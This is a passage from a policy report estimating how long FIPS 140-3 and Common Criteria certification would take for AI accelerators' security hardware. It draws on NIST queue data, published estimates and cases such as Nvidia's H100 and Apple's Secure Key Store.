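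A focused review presumably covers fewer points than a full one, so reviews of some simple software probably did become less thorough. There is no similar evidence for hardware. An accelerator's security module would not fit Lawlor's example, but it could still benefit, because quicker software reviews leave reviewers more time for everything else. The CMVP's early quality check instead saves reviewers' time by sending poor reports back to the laboratory before a full review begins, which does not lower the standard a module must meet.

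Buyers could recognise an interim certificate by its label and its two-year life, but Lawlor mentions no such label for a certificate that follows a focused review. This difference between the two shortcuts matters to anyone who relies on a certificate for its depth of review.

### Estimating the time at NIST

If the list is steady, the average number of months a module spends on it equals the number of modules on the list divided by the number certified each month. With 182 modules on the list and 44 certificates a month, the average is about four months from the submission of the report to the certificate.

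The comparison is fair in one respect, because the list includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate number. But some of these are much quicker than the review of a new module, which pulls the average down. For example, some only put a new company's name on a module that already has a certificate, and the CMVP handles such simple cases in separate, faster queues. If half of all certificates were quick cases that took one month each, the rest would have to take about seven months each to produce an average of four. NIST does not publish the real share, so this only illustrates how far the average could understate the wait for the maker of a new chip.

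The queue has also been far from steady. The same calculation for September 2025, with 236 modules and seven certificates in two months, gives a wait of more than five years, but Intel's module, which was on the list at the time, reached finalization less than eight months later. The four-month estimate could be too high or too low if the CMVP's output has changed since July.

Four months seems optimistic for a new module, judging by three submitted in 2026. According to sec-certs, a BlackBerry software module joined the list on 28 March and reached finalization 240 days later, on 23 November. An Entrust module, which sec-certs first recorded on 12 June, was still in comment rounds on 24 November, after 165 days. The software company SafeLogic announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026) that its laboratory had submitted a module on 19 May and that it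 expected a certificate by the end of the year. That module was also still in comment rounds on 24 November, after 189 days.

These cases overrepresent slow modules, because modules that joined at the same time and finished quickly had already left the list. They are best used as a check on the average, and the two together support a planning range of four to eight months. A cautious planner could start with eight months and shorten the estimate if newer lists showed modules leaving sooner.

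With two to four months of laboratory testing, the total is six to twelve months. In the earlier example, the chip sold for two years and each unit worked for five. If the maker started testing on the day of first shipment, between a quarter and a half of the units would be sold before the certificate arrived, but only about 1% to 5% of the total working time would be uncertified. Six to twelve months is well within the 17 months that would keep 90% of working time certified, but it is far too slow for a rule that bans uncertified exports, unless the maker begins testing well before launch.

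Published advice does not yet reflect the shorter queue. ABI Research still gives a wait of close to two years before review can begin and a total of 18 to 30 months. Those estimates were realistic for modules that joined the queue a few years ago, but they are a poor guide for one that joined in November 2026, when most of the modules waiting for review had been there for less than a month. A maker that relied on ABI's figures might decide that certification was hopeless for a product that is replaced every year, and a legislator might reject a workable rule for the same reason.

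The queue could grow again, though. Makers are replacing their cryptography with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Modules with the new algorithms go through the same queue as all others, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. Another change of standard could cause a backlog, as the change from FIPS 140-2 did. FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and a new edition came out in 2025. A planner should repeat the calculation with the latest list shortly before submitting a module, and should allow extra time if the product's launch depends on the result.

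### What automation could speed up

NIST is trying to automate much of the paperwork. Hawes told the January meeting that reviewers had been working through hundreds of pages of technical documents for each module, many in formats that software could not search. He said the ultimate goal was to cut validation to "days", though CyberScoop reports that he thought this could be difficult with current staffing.

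Under the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project, laboratories would submit their evidence as structured data. Software would determine the required evidence from a module's characteristics and check the submission against a set of rules. Laboratories would learn of missing or inconsistent entries immediately, instead of months later in a reviewer's comments. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from April, describes tools demonstrated in a laboratory environment.

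The tools had not yet replaced the normal process when the guide came out. In 2025, atsec reported that the project would finish that September and that NIST would then take 18 months, until around March 2027, to integrate the tools. NIST was still due to present a plan for their adoption at a conference in April 2026, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026). A maker that submits a module in early 2027 should therefore not count on any saving from automation.

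For hardware, automation would probably save the most time in the comment rounds. A reviewer may ask about a missing test result or an inconsistency between two documents, and software could catch many of these problems before the laboratory submits the report. It could also shorten the review. But even eliminating both stages would have saved only 91 days for Intel's module and 48 for Amazon's.

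The work before submission would be harder to shorten. Celi and colleagues hope that organisations will eventually be able to test their own products with automated tools and report the results directly to NIST. Automation suits algorithm tests, in which a computer can send a module thousands of inputs and check its answers, but not tests of whether someone can open a chip's package without leaving a trace, which a person has to try on a real sample. A maker whose chip failed such a test would still have to redesign the package, produce new samples and send them back to the laboratory, even if the paperwork were faster.

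## Estimating the time and cost of a Common Criteria evaluation

A Common Criteria evaluation usually takes longer than a FIPS 140-3 validation because the laboratory examines more of the product and often visits the maker's design sites. For an accelerator's security block (the root of trust with its surrounding circuits and firmware), a reasonable middle estimate is 15 months from the first documents to the certificate, including about seven months after the laboratory receives finished silicon. An experienced maker might need only six months overall, while a fault in the silicon could extend the work to two years.

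### The steps, and which need finished silicon

jtsec, a Spanish security consultancy, offers a 27-week plan for an EAL4 evaluation. The weeks below come from that plan, and the last column applies it to a chip.

| Step | What happens | Weeks | Needs finished silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security target | The laboratory checks that the claims are clear and complete | 3–6 | No |
| Design documents | The laboratory checks how the design delivers each claim | 7–12 | No |
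| User guidance | The laboratory checks the instructions for secure set-up | 7–9 | No |
| Functional tests | The laboratory repeats some of the maker's tests and adds its own | 10–14 | Yes |
| Vulnerability analysis and attack testing | The laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them | 13–19 | For the attacks |
| Development-site audit | The laboratory checks how the maker protects its designs, tools and deliveries | 15–19 | No |
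| Certifier's review | The certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate | 20–27 | No |

Consultants write the security target in the first two weeks and most of the other documents while the laboratory is working. The tasks in the plan would take 53 weeks if done one after another, and overlapping them roughly halves that time.

The security target sets the scope of the evaluation, so it is the most important document for a government that wants to rely on the result. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the US programme by Congress's auditors, if the laboratory finds a flaw in a security feature, the maker may remove that feature from the evaluation. An accelerator maker could therefore drop a faulty location check from the evaluation and still receive a certificate, unless the rule named the functions that the security target must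 include.

The laboratory then uses the design documents to trace each claim to the parts of the product that implement it. For a new design, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), written for European evaluations, puts assessing the security architecture before the detailed design. A maker that follows this order can correct a weak architecture while it is still only a document.

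jtsec schedules the site audit late, but a maker could arrange it earlier because it does not depend on the finished chip. In a chip evaluation, the evaluators visit the production site as well as the design offices. Most accelerator designers have their chips made by another company, such as TSMC, so that company would have to take part. A laboratory can reuse an existing certificate for a site instead of auditing it from the beginning.

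Attack testing needs real silicon more than any other step. The Joint Interpretation Library describes how evaluators start with a list of known attacks on similar chips. They remove attacks that the design clearly blocks, add new ones based on the code, and adapt the rest to the product. For example, if the code checks only once before it releases a secret, evaluators may try to disturb the chip at that moment so that the check gives the wrong answer. They may also measure the chip's power use to work out a secret key. Simulations can help prepare these attacks, but whether the attacks succeed depends on the physical behaviour of the manufactured chip.

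The evaluators rate the difficulty of each successful attack, including the time, skill and equipment it takes. The product fails if an attack succeeds at or below the difficulty the certificate is meant to cover. A harder attack counts as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass. A certified chip may therefore have weaknesses that the laboratory knows about but only a better-equipped attacker could exploit.

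### Published durations and costs

The best-known figures date from October 2004. *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004) reported a talk by Jean Schaffer, then director of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs Common Criteria certification in the United States. Schaffer said the laboratories reported testing costs of $300,000 to $750,000 at EAL4 and $100,000 to $170,000 at EAL2. Schaffer was defending the programme against complaints about cost and delay, so had little reason to exaggerate the costs. A University of Texas lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives the same figures. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since 2004, which would make the EAL4 range about $500,000 to $1.3 million today.

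Some other estimates come from companies that sell evaluation services. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, a sales page from a Hungarian laboratory, repeats the claim in QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), an association of people who work with the standard, gives its own estimate in *How long does evaluation take?*

| Source | Date | Duration | What it covers |
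|---|---|---|---|
| Yasin | 2004 | 12 to 24 months at EAL4 | Testing, as laboratories reported it |
| GAO | 2006 | About 6 months | Writing the documents before testing begins |
| CCUF | 2020 | About 12 months | Everything from preparation to certificate |
| jtsec | Undated | 27 weeks at EAL4 | Security target to certificate |
| CCLab | 2025–2026 | 4 months at EAL4+ | The evaluation, after any preparation |

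Much of the disagreement about how long an evaluation takes comes from different starting points. GAO found that product makers count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Certification bodies often start later, when a project formally registers with them, according to atsec's *How long is a piece of string?* (2013).

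The newer estimates agree once they cover the same work. In jtsec's plan, the laboratory works from week 3 to week 19, and those 17 weeks are almost exactly the four months that CCLab advertises. The security target and the certifier's review bring the total to 27 weeks. If the maker instead needs GAO's six months to write its documents before the laboratory can start, the total rises to 51 weeks, which matches the Users Forum's typical year. Using the four-month claim to plan that whole project would underestimate its length by about eight months.

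Another estimate suggests that evaluations in the 2000s often took even longer. In February 2006, NIAP had 142 products in evaluation, and five to seven more entered each month. Dividing 142 by the monthly entries gives an average stay of 20 to 28 months. This calculation assumes that the number of products in evaluation was fairly steady, and that number had grown by only 16 since September 2004. But atsec notes that some makers used "in evaluation" status as a substitute for a certificate when selling to governments. Those makers had little reason to hurry, so the average overstates the time a motivated maker needed.

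Products were delayed more often than they failed. Schaffer said that NIAP had approved every product evaluated by October 2004. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and GAO found that makers who responded quickly usually finished sooner.

### What official statistics cover

Official statistics mostly count certificates and contain little information on how long they took to obtain. *Market of Cybersecurity Assessments 2021* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, tracks the numbers of assessed products and assessment bodies between 2021 and 2025. *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk at the main Common Criteria conference, ICCC, breaks certificates down by laboratory, vendor, region and level. The European Commission acknowledges gaps in the data on the uptake and impact of certification schemes in its *Commission Staff Working Document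 Evaluation* (2026).

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) gives exact dates for the end of an evaluation. It examined NIAP's approval of two products from Ivanti, a maker of remote-access software. The laboratory finished its reports on 15 December 2023, and NIAP certified the products on 23 February 2024. Those ten weeks are close to the eight weeks that jtsec allows for the certifier's review.

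The interval also caused a problem. Ivanti disclosed five vulnerabilities between 10 January and 8 February, and attackers were already exploiting some of them. On 6 February the laboratory searched public records again and did some retesting with Ivanti's patches. Two days later Ivanti disclosed the fifth vulnerability, which NIAP officials did not know about when they issued the certificates. The inspector general recommended a new search before each certification, with further laboratory testing if it found anything. This would make a certificate more reliable when issued, but a late disclosure could add weeks to the final stage.

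### Smart cards and secure chips

Smart cards are the closest match to a tamper-resistant block in an accelerator, because their makers must also assume that an attacker holds the chip. Their certificates often say "EAL4+" or "EAL5+". The plus sign means the laboratory applied requirements beyond the standard set for that level. One common addition is AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis. At that level, evaluators use their knowledge of the design to attempt attacks that need great skill and resources.

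An EAL4+ certificate can involve attack testing as severe as that for an EAL5+ certificate. EAL5 requires a more rigorous description of the design, which means more work for the maker and the laboratory but not necessarily more severe attack testing. A government worried about smugglers should specify the AVA_VAN level as well as the EAL.

Almost all experience with AVA_VAN.5 comes from smart cards. *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017) reported that smart cards made up 41% of all recent certificates but 92% of those with AVA_VAN.5. Laboratories know how to attack small security chips, but they would be less familiar with a security block that shares a package with thousands of computing cores.

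The Joint Interpretation Library says that an EAL4+ evaluation of a smart card with AVA_VAN.5 can be done in six months if the developers have Common Criteria training and the evaluators already know the type of product. The schedule also depends on plenty of evaluators being available, every document arriving on time and no serious problem appearing. Most importantly, another evaluation must have already covered the chip itself, so the six months are for the software on top.

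An accelerator maker that designed its own security block would need to have the hardware evaluated too. If that also took six months and had to finish before the firmware evaluation began, the two would take a year even under these favourable conditions. The maker could save some of that time by having the hardware and firmware evaluated together, or by using a block that already had a certificate. Makers of secure chips rarely publish when an evaluation began, so it is not possible to tell from a certificate's date alone whether they usually finish this quickly.

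### The US route

In the United States, the laboratory tests a product against a protection profile that NIAP has approved, and the result has no EAL. Agencies must choose from NIAP's list when they buy commercial products to protect national security systems, so an accelerator maker that wanted to sell to them for that use would need a suitable profile.

NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) promises makers that this approach is faster and cheaper, but gives no figures. The claim is reasonable, since a profile settles many questions about scope and testing in advance. Schaffer's EAL2 range, about $170,000 to $290,000 at today's prices, may be a rough guide to the cost.

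NIAP also limits how long a formal evaluation may last. When it was cutting the limit to 90 days in 2013, atsec, which runs a testing laboratory, objected that laboratories would do most of the work before registering the project. It argued that evaluations would then take 90 days longer than before for everyone except NIAP. A more recent account by atsec shows that NIAP still sets a termination date, by which a maker must have fixed any vulnerabilities or submitted a plan to do so.

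The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2023) gives a complete set of deadlines. The laboratory must complete the design work within two months, testing within four and a half, and everything within six. The six months begin after the laboratory has evaluated the security target. A product that misses a deadline comes off the public list of products in evaluation, which keeps the list current. The laboratory can continue and the product can still receive a certificate, so the project may take longer than six months.

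A Common Criteria evaluation can also depend on cryptographic tests that NIST oversees. NIAP and the Canadian centre require certificates for a product's cryptographic algorithms. The Canadian centre requires a full FIPS validation if the maker uses no protection profile and the product's main purpose is cryptography. That would add the six to twelve months estimated for FIPS 140-3, unless the maker did both at the same time.

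The main weakness of the US route for chip governance is its shallow attack testing. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the vulnerability assessment includes a search of public records and tests for known vulnerabilities. That works well for a product family with a long public history, but the search would find little on a newly designed security block. A profile for governance mechanisms would have to explicitly require testing against physical attacks.

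### The European route

In Europe, the EUCC scheme has replaced the national Common Criteria schemes. It went live on 27 February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, and the French authorities issued its first two certificates six weeks later, one of them for a Thales smart card. Six weeks is too short for a complete evaluation of such a product, so most of the work probably took place before the launch. These early certificates therefore don't show that the new scheme is much faster.

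EUCC's two assurance levels are "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and "high", which corresponds to levels 3 to 5 (EUR-Lex, 2025). The label "high" alone is too vague for a rule about smuggled chips because it covers everything from moderate attacks to the most demanding ones.

A "substantial" certificate should usually take less time, because the laboratory tries easier attacks and examines less of the design. Private certification bodies can also issue certificates at this level, and ENISA reports that one in Spain has done so. This gives makers more choice if the public bodies are busy. "High" would suit tamper-resistant hardware better, but a maker should plan for a longer evaluation, like those for smart cards.

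A maker may be able to serve both the European and US markets with one evaluation. atsec reports that it completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the products also appeared on NIAP's list. An accelerator's European evaluation would have to use a protection profile that NIAP accepts.

### When no protection profile exists

Two existing US profiles come close to covering accelerators. The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* covers hardware that can host an operating system, such as servers and laptops. An accelerator inside a server would not fit well. The profile for dedicated security components is a better match. The DSC-iTC, the international group that writes it, describes such a component as a separate area of a device that stores and processes secrets in isolation. The component's services include protecting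 those secrets, proving facts about them and destroying them.

Germany's certification body has also approved the profile PP-0117, which covers secure subsystems inside larger chips and requires AVA_VAN.5. A root of trust could probably use one of these profiles, but neither was written for a location check or a usage meter.

In 2013, atsec estimated that writing a new profile typically took close to two years, which brought the whole project to at least three. Most of that time goes into reaching agreement among government bodies, makers and laboratories. By comparison, the DSC-iTC allows at most 45 days for comments on its first public draft.

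Governments and makers have to complete the three-year project of writing a profile only once, rather than for every yearly chip, because later chips can use the same profile. The delay therefore affects when a rule can first apply. A government could start work on a profile while it was still drafting the rule, or extend the existing profile for security components. In Europe, a maker could write its own security target without a profile.

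### Evaluation alongside development

Much of the evaluation doesn't require a physical chip, so a maker can begin while it is still designing one. One company that GAO visited had entered evaluation before releasing its product. A 2020 industry presentation on ENISA's website claims that an evaluation run alongside development lasts only about one month longer than the development. The presentation promotes Common Criteria and does not name the products behind the figure.

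jtsec's plan allows a rough test of the claim. Suppose the laboratory has finished everything except its tests on the final chip. Attack testing would take seven weeks, with the functional tests running at the same time, and the certifier's review would take another eight. The certificate would arrive 15 weeks after the chip reached the laboratory, or about three and a half months.

To reduce this to one month, the laboratory would have to do most of its attack testing on early samples, and the certifier would have to review results as they arrived. Both are possible. US certifiers were already reviewing results in stages when GAO visited, and the Joint Interpretation Library describes European certifiers as monitoring the work throughout. But tests on early samples help only if the final chip has the same security hardware.

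The claim also depends on what counts as the end of development. A maker usually has working samples months before it ships a chip in volume. If development ends at volume shipment, the laboratory could do its 15 weeks of work before then, and the certificate could even arrive early. If it ends when the maker sends the final design to the factory, one month is impossible, because the laboratory would not yet have a chip to test.

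The atsec presentation *Faster Evaluations* (2013) argues that having everyone start at once is ineffective because the laboratory depends on the developer's documents. If the design keeps changing, evaluators have to read the same documents several times. This is a good reason to wait until the security block is stable, but that can happen long before the rest of the accelerator is stable. The one-month claim is therefore believable for an experienced smart-card maker with a familiar design, but too optimistic for a first accelerator.

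### Fixed-time schemes and SESIP

Some European schemes cap the evaluator's effort in advance and test only as deeply as that allows. France's CSPN normally allows 25 person-days, plus 10 if the product contains cryptography, spread over about two months. If a laboratory charged €1,200 a day, the work would cost €30,000 to €42,000. Germany introduced a similar scheme, the BSZ, in 2021, and the two countries recognise each other's certificates. EN 17640, a European standard rather than a certification scheme, gives scheme designers a common method for choosing the evaluation tasks and the time for each.

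The length of the whole project can vary even when the testing period is fixed, because preparation time varies. CPA, a British scheme that covers smart-meter equipment, is lighter than Common Criteria. Even so, according to the Smart Energy Code Company's *CPA Initial Evaluation Process & Estimated Timelines*, the initial consultancy, application, planning and approval take a total of 55 to 145 working days (11 to 29 weeks) before the main testing starts.

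A fixed-time scheme saves time by omitting much of the design review and the full audit of development sites. For an accelerator, the limits on physical attack testing would matter more. Evaluators might need weeks just to open the package and find the right circuits, so 35 days would leave them little time to develop a new attack. A fixed-time evaluation could still catch ordinary mistakes in firmware or configuration.

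SESIP, a method from the industry group GlobalPlatform, adapts Common Criteria to the chips and software platforms inside connected devices. Its five levels range from a self-assessment by the developer to attack testing at AVA_VAN.5. Developers choose their claims from a standard catalogue and write fewer documents than for a full Common Criteria evaluation. The time and cost depend on the level, and if a rule required only "SESIP certification", the maker could choose the weakest level. The top levels could suit an accelerator's security block, but a SESIP certificate would not put the product on NIAP's list.

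### Estimates for an accelerator's security block

The estimates below are for a block that the maker designs itself and has evaluated at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. They assume that a suitable profile exists or that the chosen scheme does not require one.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Experienced maker, documents ready, no serious faults | First evaluation, with faults that firmware can fix | First evaluation, with a fault that needs new silicon |
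| Start of preparation to certificate | 6 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| First finished silicon to certificate | 4 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| Cost | $500,000 | $900,000 | $1.3 million or more |

The low estimate follows jtsec's plan, in which the laboratory needs the product from week 10 and the certificate arrives 18 weeks later. It also agrees with the six months that the Joint Interpretation Library describes as achievable, although that figure leaves out the chip. The low estimate suits only a maker that has already completed a similar evaluation.

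The middle estimate starts from 51 weeks, which is jtsec's plan plus GAO's six months of paperwork. It adds three months for one round of fixes and for slower attack testing on an unfamiliar chip. The high estimate adds nine months to redesign the block, manufacture it again and repeat the affected tests. These additions are judgements, since there are no published measurements for accelerators. If the US route also required a new profile, the total would be three years or more.

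The costs cover the low end, middle and high end of Schaffer's EAL4 range at today's prices. They exclude new silicon, which could cost far more than the evaluation. As with FIPS 140-3, a maker can save money by keeping the security functions in a small part of the chip, which GAO found can limit how much the laboratory must examine. Even at $1.3 million, cost should rarely determine whether a large maker seeks an evaluation.

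The certification lag also depends on when the laboratory receives finished silicon. If it arrives six months before volume shipment, the certificate would come two months before shipment in the low estimate, one month after in the middle estimate, and ten months after in the high estimate. With sales spread evenly over two years, about 4% of units would ship before the certificate in the middle case. In the high case, about 42% would already be sold, and the certificate would never cover them.

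## Checking the estimates against chips that went through

Nvidia's H100 GPU is the most direct test of these estimates because it is an AI accelerator that has completed a FIPS 140-3 validation. Its certificate came nearly four years after the first volume shipment. Most of the delay came before the laboratory's report reached NIST, where it spent six to eight months, which fits the planning range of four to eight months. Other makers' chips are further evidence that hardware spends much longer with the laboratory than the two to four months Lawlor gives for a Level 1 module.

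### The Nvidia H100

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announced the H100 |
| Late 2022 | Nvidia began shipping it in volume |
| 22 February 2024 | NIST first listed it as under test |
| 25 August 2025 | NIST listed it again, with this new date |
| 30 November 2025 | It was still with the laboratory |
| 9 February 2026 | It was waiting for a reviewer at the CMVP |
| 24 July 2026 | The CMVP was reviewing it |
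| 28 July to 5 August 2026 | The CMVP issued certificate 5446, at Level 2 |

Archived copies of NIST's lists show that it received the report within a ten-week period. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025) lists the H100 as still under test on 30 November, and its *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists the chip in the CMVP's queue by 9 February.

*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia, gives the certificate's number (5446) and level but not its date. The date can be estimated from atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, which dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026 and number 5461 to 5 August. The numbers on that list rise in date order, so the CMVP must have issued 5446 between those dates, probably near 28 July.

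The H100 was still in review on 24 July, according to sec-certs, so any comment rounds and the final check took at most 12 days. Comment rounds alone took longer than that for Intel's network module and Amazon's Nitro module.

Corsec does not name the certified firmware or hardware version, but an operator can look up both in the module's security policy, which NIST posts publicly with the certificate. Level 2 also limits the certificate's value for governance. It requires hardware to show evidence of tampering, but a smuggler who keeps the chip has little reason to care about that evidence.

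The total delay has three parts:

| Part of the delay | Length | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| First volume shipment to first listing | 14–17 months | One third |
| First listing to the report's arrival at NIST | 21–24 months | One half |
| Report's arrival to certificate | 6–8 months | One sixth |
| Total | 43–46 months | |

A shorter queue at NIST would have removed only a small part of this delay. Even if the CMVP had approved the report on the day it arrived, the certificate would have come about three years after the first shipment. When the certificate did arrive, Nvidia had been selling Blackwell for about a year and a half and was about to ship Rubin. If the H100 sells for four years and each unit works for five, Nvidia had sold over 90% of the units by then, and about a third of the H100s' total working time will be uncertified.

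An accelerator may not need nearly four years to be certified. Nvidia could sell the H100 without a certificate, and the chip did not appear on NIST's list until more than a year after it first shipped. A maker that needed a certificate to export its chips would have a strong reason to start sooner.

### Why NIST listed the H100 twice

The project's second listing is dated 18 months after its first. The October 2025 list archived by sec-certs gives the later date, so anyone who used only that list would count 11 months from listing to certificate instead of 29.

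The most likely explanation is the 18-month limit on listing that SafeLogic describes. SafeLogic suggests that NIST set the limit because it was tired of vendors who cited their "in process" status as evidence of conformance without seriously trying to finish. Eighteen months from 22 February 2024 is Friday 22 August 2025, and the H100's new date is the following Monday.

The dates of other modules support this explanation. The oldest date shown is 8 March 2024 on the lists of October 2025, November 2025, February 2026 and 28 November 2026. This would happen if NIST had been removing modules after 18 months and stopped in early September 2025. The H100 would have reached the 18-month limit about two weeks before the removals stopped.

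If so, the relisting was a formality, and Nvidia and its laboratory took 21 to 24 months to produce the report. Nvidia may instead have started again in August 2025, perhaps with new firmware or a different laboratory. The report would then have taken three to six months and the whole validation 11 months, which is within the earlier estimate of six to twelve. The matching dates make the time limit the likelier explanation. In either case, we can't tell how much of the time the laboratory spent testing, because a module can be listed before testing begins.

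### Nvidia's Vera module

Nvidia started much earlier with its 2026 platform. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (sec-certs, 2026) lists a module called Vera PSC with a date of 13 January 2026, at least six months before Nvidia shipped Vera Rubin systems in volume.

The module also moved faster at NIST. sec-certs first recorded it there on 21 August 2026, at the fee stage. It began waiting for a reviewer on 25 August and entered review 22 days later, on 16 September. The Intel and Amazon modules had each waited more than eight months.

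The Vera module was still in review on 6 November, but NIST's list of 20 November shows no Nvidia module. The CMVP may have certified it, Nvidia may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of the ten unnamed modules on that list. The CMVP is unlikely to have dropped it for delay, because the 2025 manual first requires at least 180 days without an answer from the laboratory, and the review had begun only 65 days earlier. Certification seems most likely, because the H100 also went from review to certificate in less than two weeks. A planner should check NIST's database of validated modules before citing Vera as a success.

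If the CMVP certified the module, the process took about ten months from the first listing, including about three at NIST. The certificate would have come within four months of the first volume shipment, compared with 43 to 46 months for the H100. The same company would have cut the lag by more than three years, mainly by starting the process before launch.

However, a certificate for the Vera module would not cover the Rubin GPU. Vera is the general-purpose processor that works alongside the GPUs, and NIST's lists give only the module's name, not what it protects. A regulator who relied on a Rubin GPU's report of its own location or firmware would need assurance about the GPU's root of trust, even if Vera were certified.

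### Apple's yearly releases

Apple already does what a yearly certification rule would require of an accelerator maker. It releases new operating systems every autumn and has their cryptographic modules validated. The modules for OS 26 entered testing on 17 October 2025, and those for OS 27 followed on 16 and 23 October 2026. On 20 November 2026, 13 months after they entered testing, none of the four OS 26 modules on NIST's list had a certificate. The CMVP had begun reviewing one of them on 16 October 2026, the day the first OS 27 modules entered testing.

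Apple's software modules perform cryptography for applications and for the core of the operating system. Its hardware module, the Secure Key Store, is a better comparison for an accelerator's root of trust because it holds keys inside Apple's own chips. Most of its versions are rated Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The dates below are for the main versions on Apple's own chips, and the certificate dates come from atsec. Apple renumbered its operating systems in 2025, so OS 26 followed version 18.

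| Version | Software certificates | Hardware certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | December 2022 | August 2024 |
| 12.0 | October 2024 | June 2025 |
| 13.0 | July and September 2025 | May and June 2026 |
| 14.0 | March and May 2026 | June 2026 |
| 18.3 | March and July 2026 | June 2026 |
| OS 26 | In comment rounds on 20 November 2026 | In review on 20 November 2026 |

On 3 June 2026, the CMVP issued five hardware certificates, for versions 13.0, 14.0 and 18.3. Apple had released those versions in different years, but the CMVP approved them together as it worked through its backlog. A customer who insisted on certified hardware would have received nothing new for almost a year, and then modules for three versions within two weeks.

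The gap between software and hardware certificates has narrowed at the same time. Hardware certificates came 20 months after the software ones for version 11.1, about eight to ten months later for 12.0 and 13.0, and at most about two months later for 14.0. For 18.3, the hardware certificates came before the last software one. This suggests that hardware no longer waits much longer than software at NIST, though clearing the backlog may have shortened the most recent gaps.

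Hardware modules still seem to spend longer with the laboratory than software modules. By 24 July 2026 the two OS 26 software modules had reached NIST, but no OS 26 hardware module was on the list. Unless NIST was withholding the hardware module's name, that module had spent more than nine months with the laboratory, compared with at most nine for the software.

Apple's overlapping validations produce a steady supply of certificates, but each one arrives late. In November 2026 its newest certified version was 18.3, two releases behind OS 27. An accelerator maker that copied this approach would always have a certified product to offer a patient government buyer, though an old one. Apple's modules also enter testing about a month after release, so the lag can't be shorter than the full validation. A chipmaker with early samples could start testing before launch, as Nvidia did with Vera.

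### AMD and Intel processors

AMD certifies the small security coprocessor inside each processor instead of the whole chip. atsec's list contains 11 certificates for these coprocessors, issued between December 2022 and April 2026, and most cover a single chip family. Two are for the data-centre processors Genoa and Turin. AMD launched Genoa in November 2022 and received its certificate in January 2025, about 26 months later. It launched Turin in October 2024 and received the certificate about 12 months later.

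That improvement may not be a trend. AMD's Strix laptop processors went on sale in July 2024 and weren't certified until April 2026, about 20 months later. All of the AMD coprocessor certificates since Genoa's are at Level 1, so a higher level with physical testing might have taken longer. Even so, AMD got Turin's security block certified within about a year of launch, while the CMVP's queue was still long, which shows that a large chipmaker can do it that quickly.

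Intel's experience is closer to the H100's. The security engine for its Meteor Lake processors entered testing on 12 April 2024 and was still with the laboratory on 9 February 2026, nearly 22 months later. It had reached NIST by 24 July under a slightly different name. By 20 November it was no longer on the displayed list, and its outcome is as uncertain as Vera's.

Intel then put modules for its newer Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake, Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake processor families into testing, all on 16 January 2026. All of them were still in testing on 28 November, more than ten months later. Testing families together can save a maker some preparation, but the older ones then have to wait for the newer ones.

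Some Intel modules stalled even after reaching NIST. Intel and Google submitted modules with the same name, for an engine that encrypts data on its way to storage. One of Google's was at the final stage on 24 July 2026. Two of Intel's had gone back to the laboratory for correction in late May and early June and were still there on 20 November. If the modules share a design, as their names suggest, the difference came from the reports or from how quickly each company and its laboratory corrected them.

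### What the cases change in the estimates

These cases support the estimate for NIST's part of the process but suggest that the laboratory's part takes longer than estimated. The first column of figures below shows the time from the date on NIST's list to the report's arrival, so it includes any time the laboratory spent waiting for the maker.

| Module | With maker and laboratory | At NIST | Position in late November 2026 |
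|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 21–24 months | 6–8 months | Certified |
| Nvidia Vera PSC | 7 months | About 3 months | No longer displayed |
| Apple OS 26 software | 4–9 months | At least 4 months | In comment rounds |
| Apple OS 26 hardware | 9–12 months | At least 1 month | In review |
| Intel Meteor Lake | 22–27 months | 9 months at most | No longer displayed |
| Intel Arrow, Lunar and Panther Lake | At least 10 months | | Under test |

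None of the hardware modules reached NIST in less than seven months. For an experienced maker with a firm launch date, seven to twelve months is more realistic than Lawlor's estimate of two to four. Adding four to eight months at NIST gives a total of 11 to 20 months. The H100 and Meteor Lake show that a slow project can need two years before NIST receives the report.

If a maker started certification on the day of first shipment, a delay of 11 to 20 months would be hard to fit into a yearly release cycle. With two years of sales and a five-year service life, 46% to 83% of units would be sold before the certificate arrived, but only 4% to 14% of all working time would be uncertified. A 20-month delay would be three months over the 17-month limit for keeping 90% of working time certified.

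The revised range is based on a few modules whose makers faced no legal deadline. It is probably too long for a maker that treats certification as a condition of launch, and it may be too short for a first attempt at Level 3 or 4, since the H100 needed only Level 2.

These cases can't be used to check the 15-month estimate for a Common Criteria evaluation, because NIST's lists cover only cryptographic modules. The certification bodies keep separate lists of Common Criteria certificates, which a planner should search by maker and product name before concluding that no accelerator has a certificate.

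### Accelerators missing from NIST's lists

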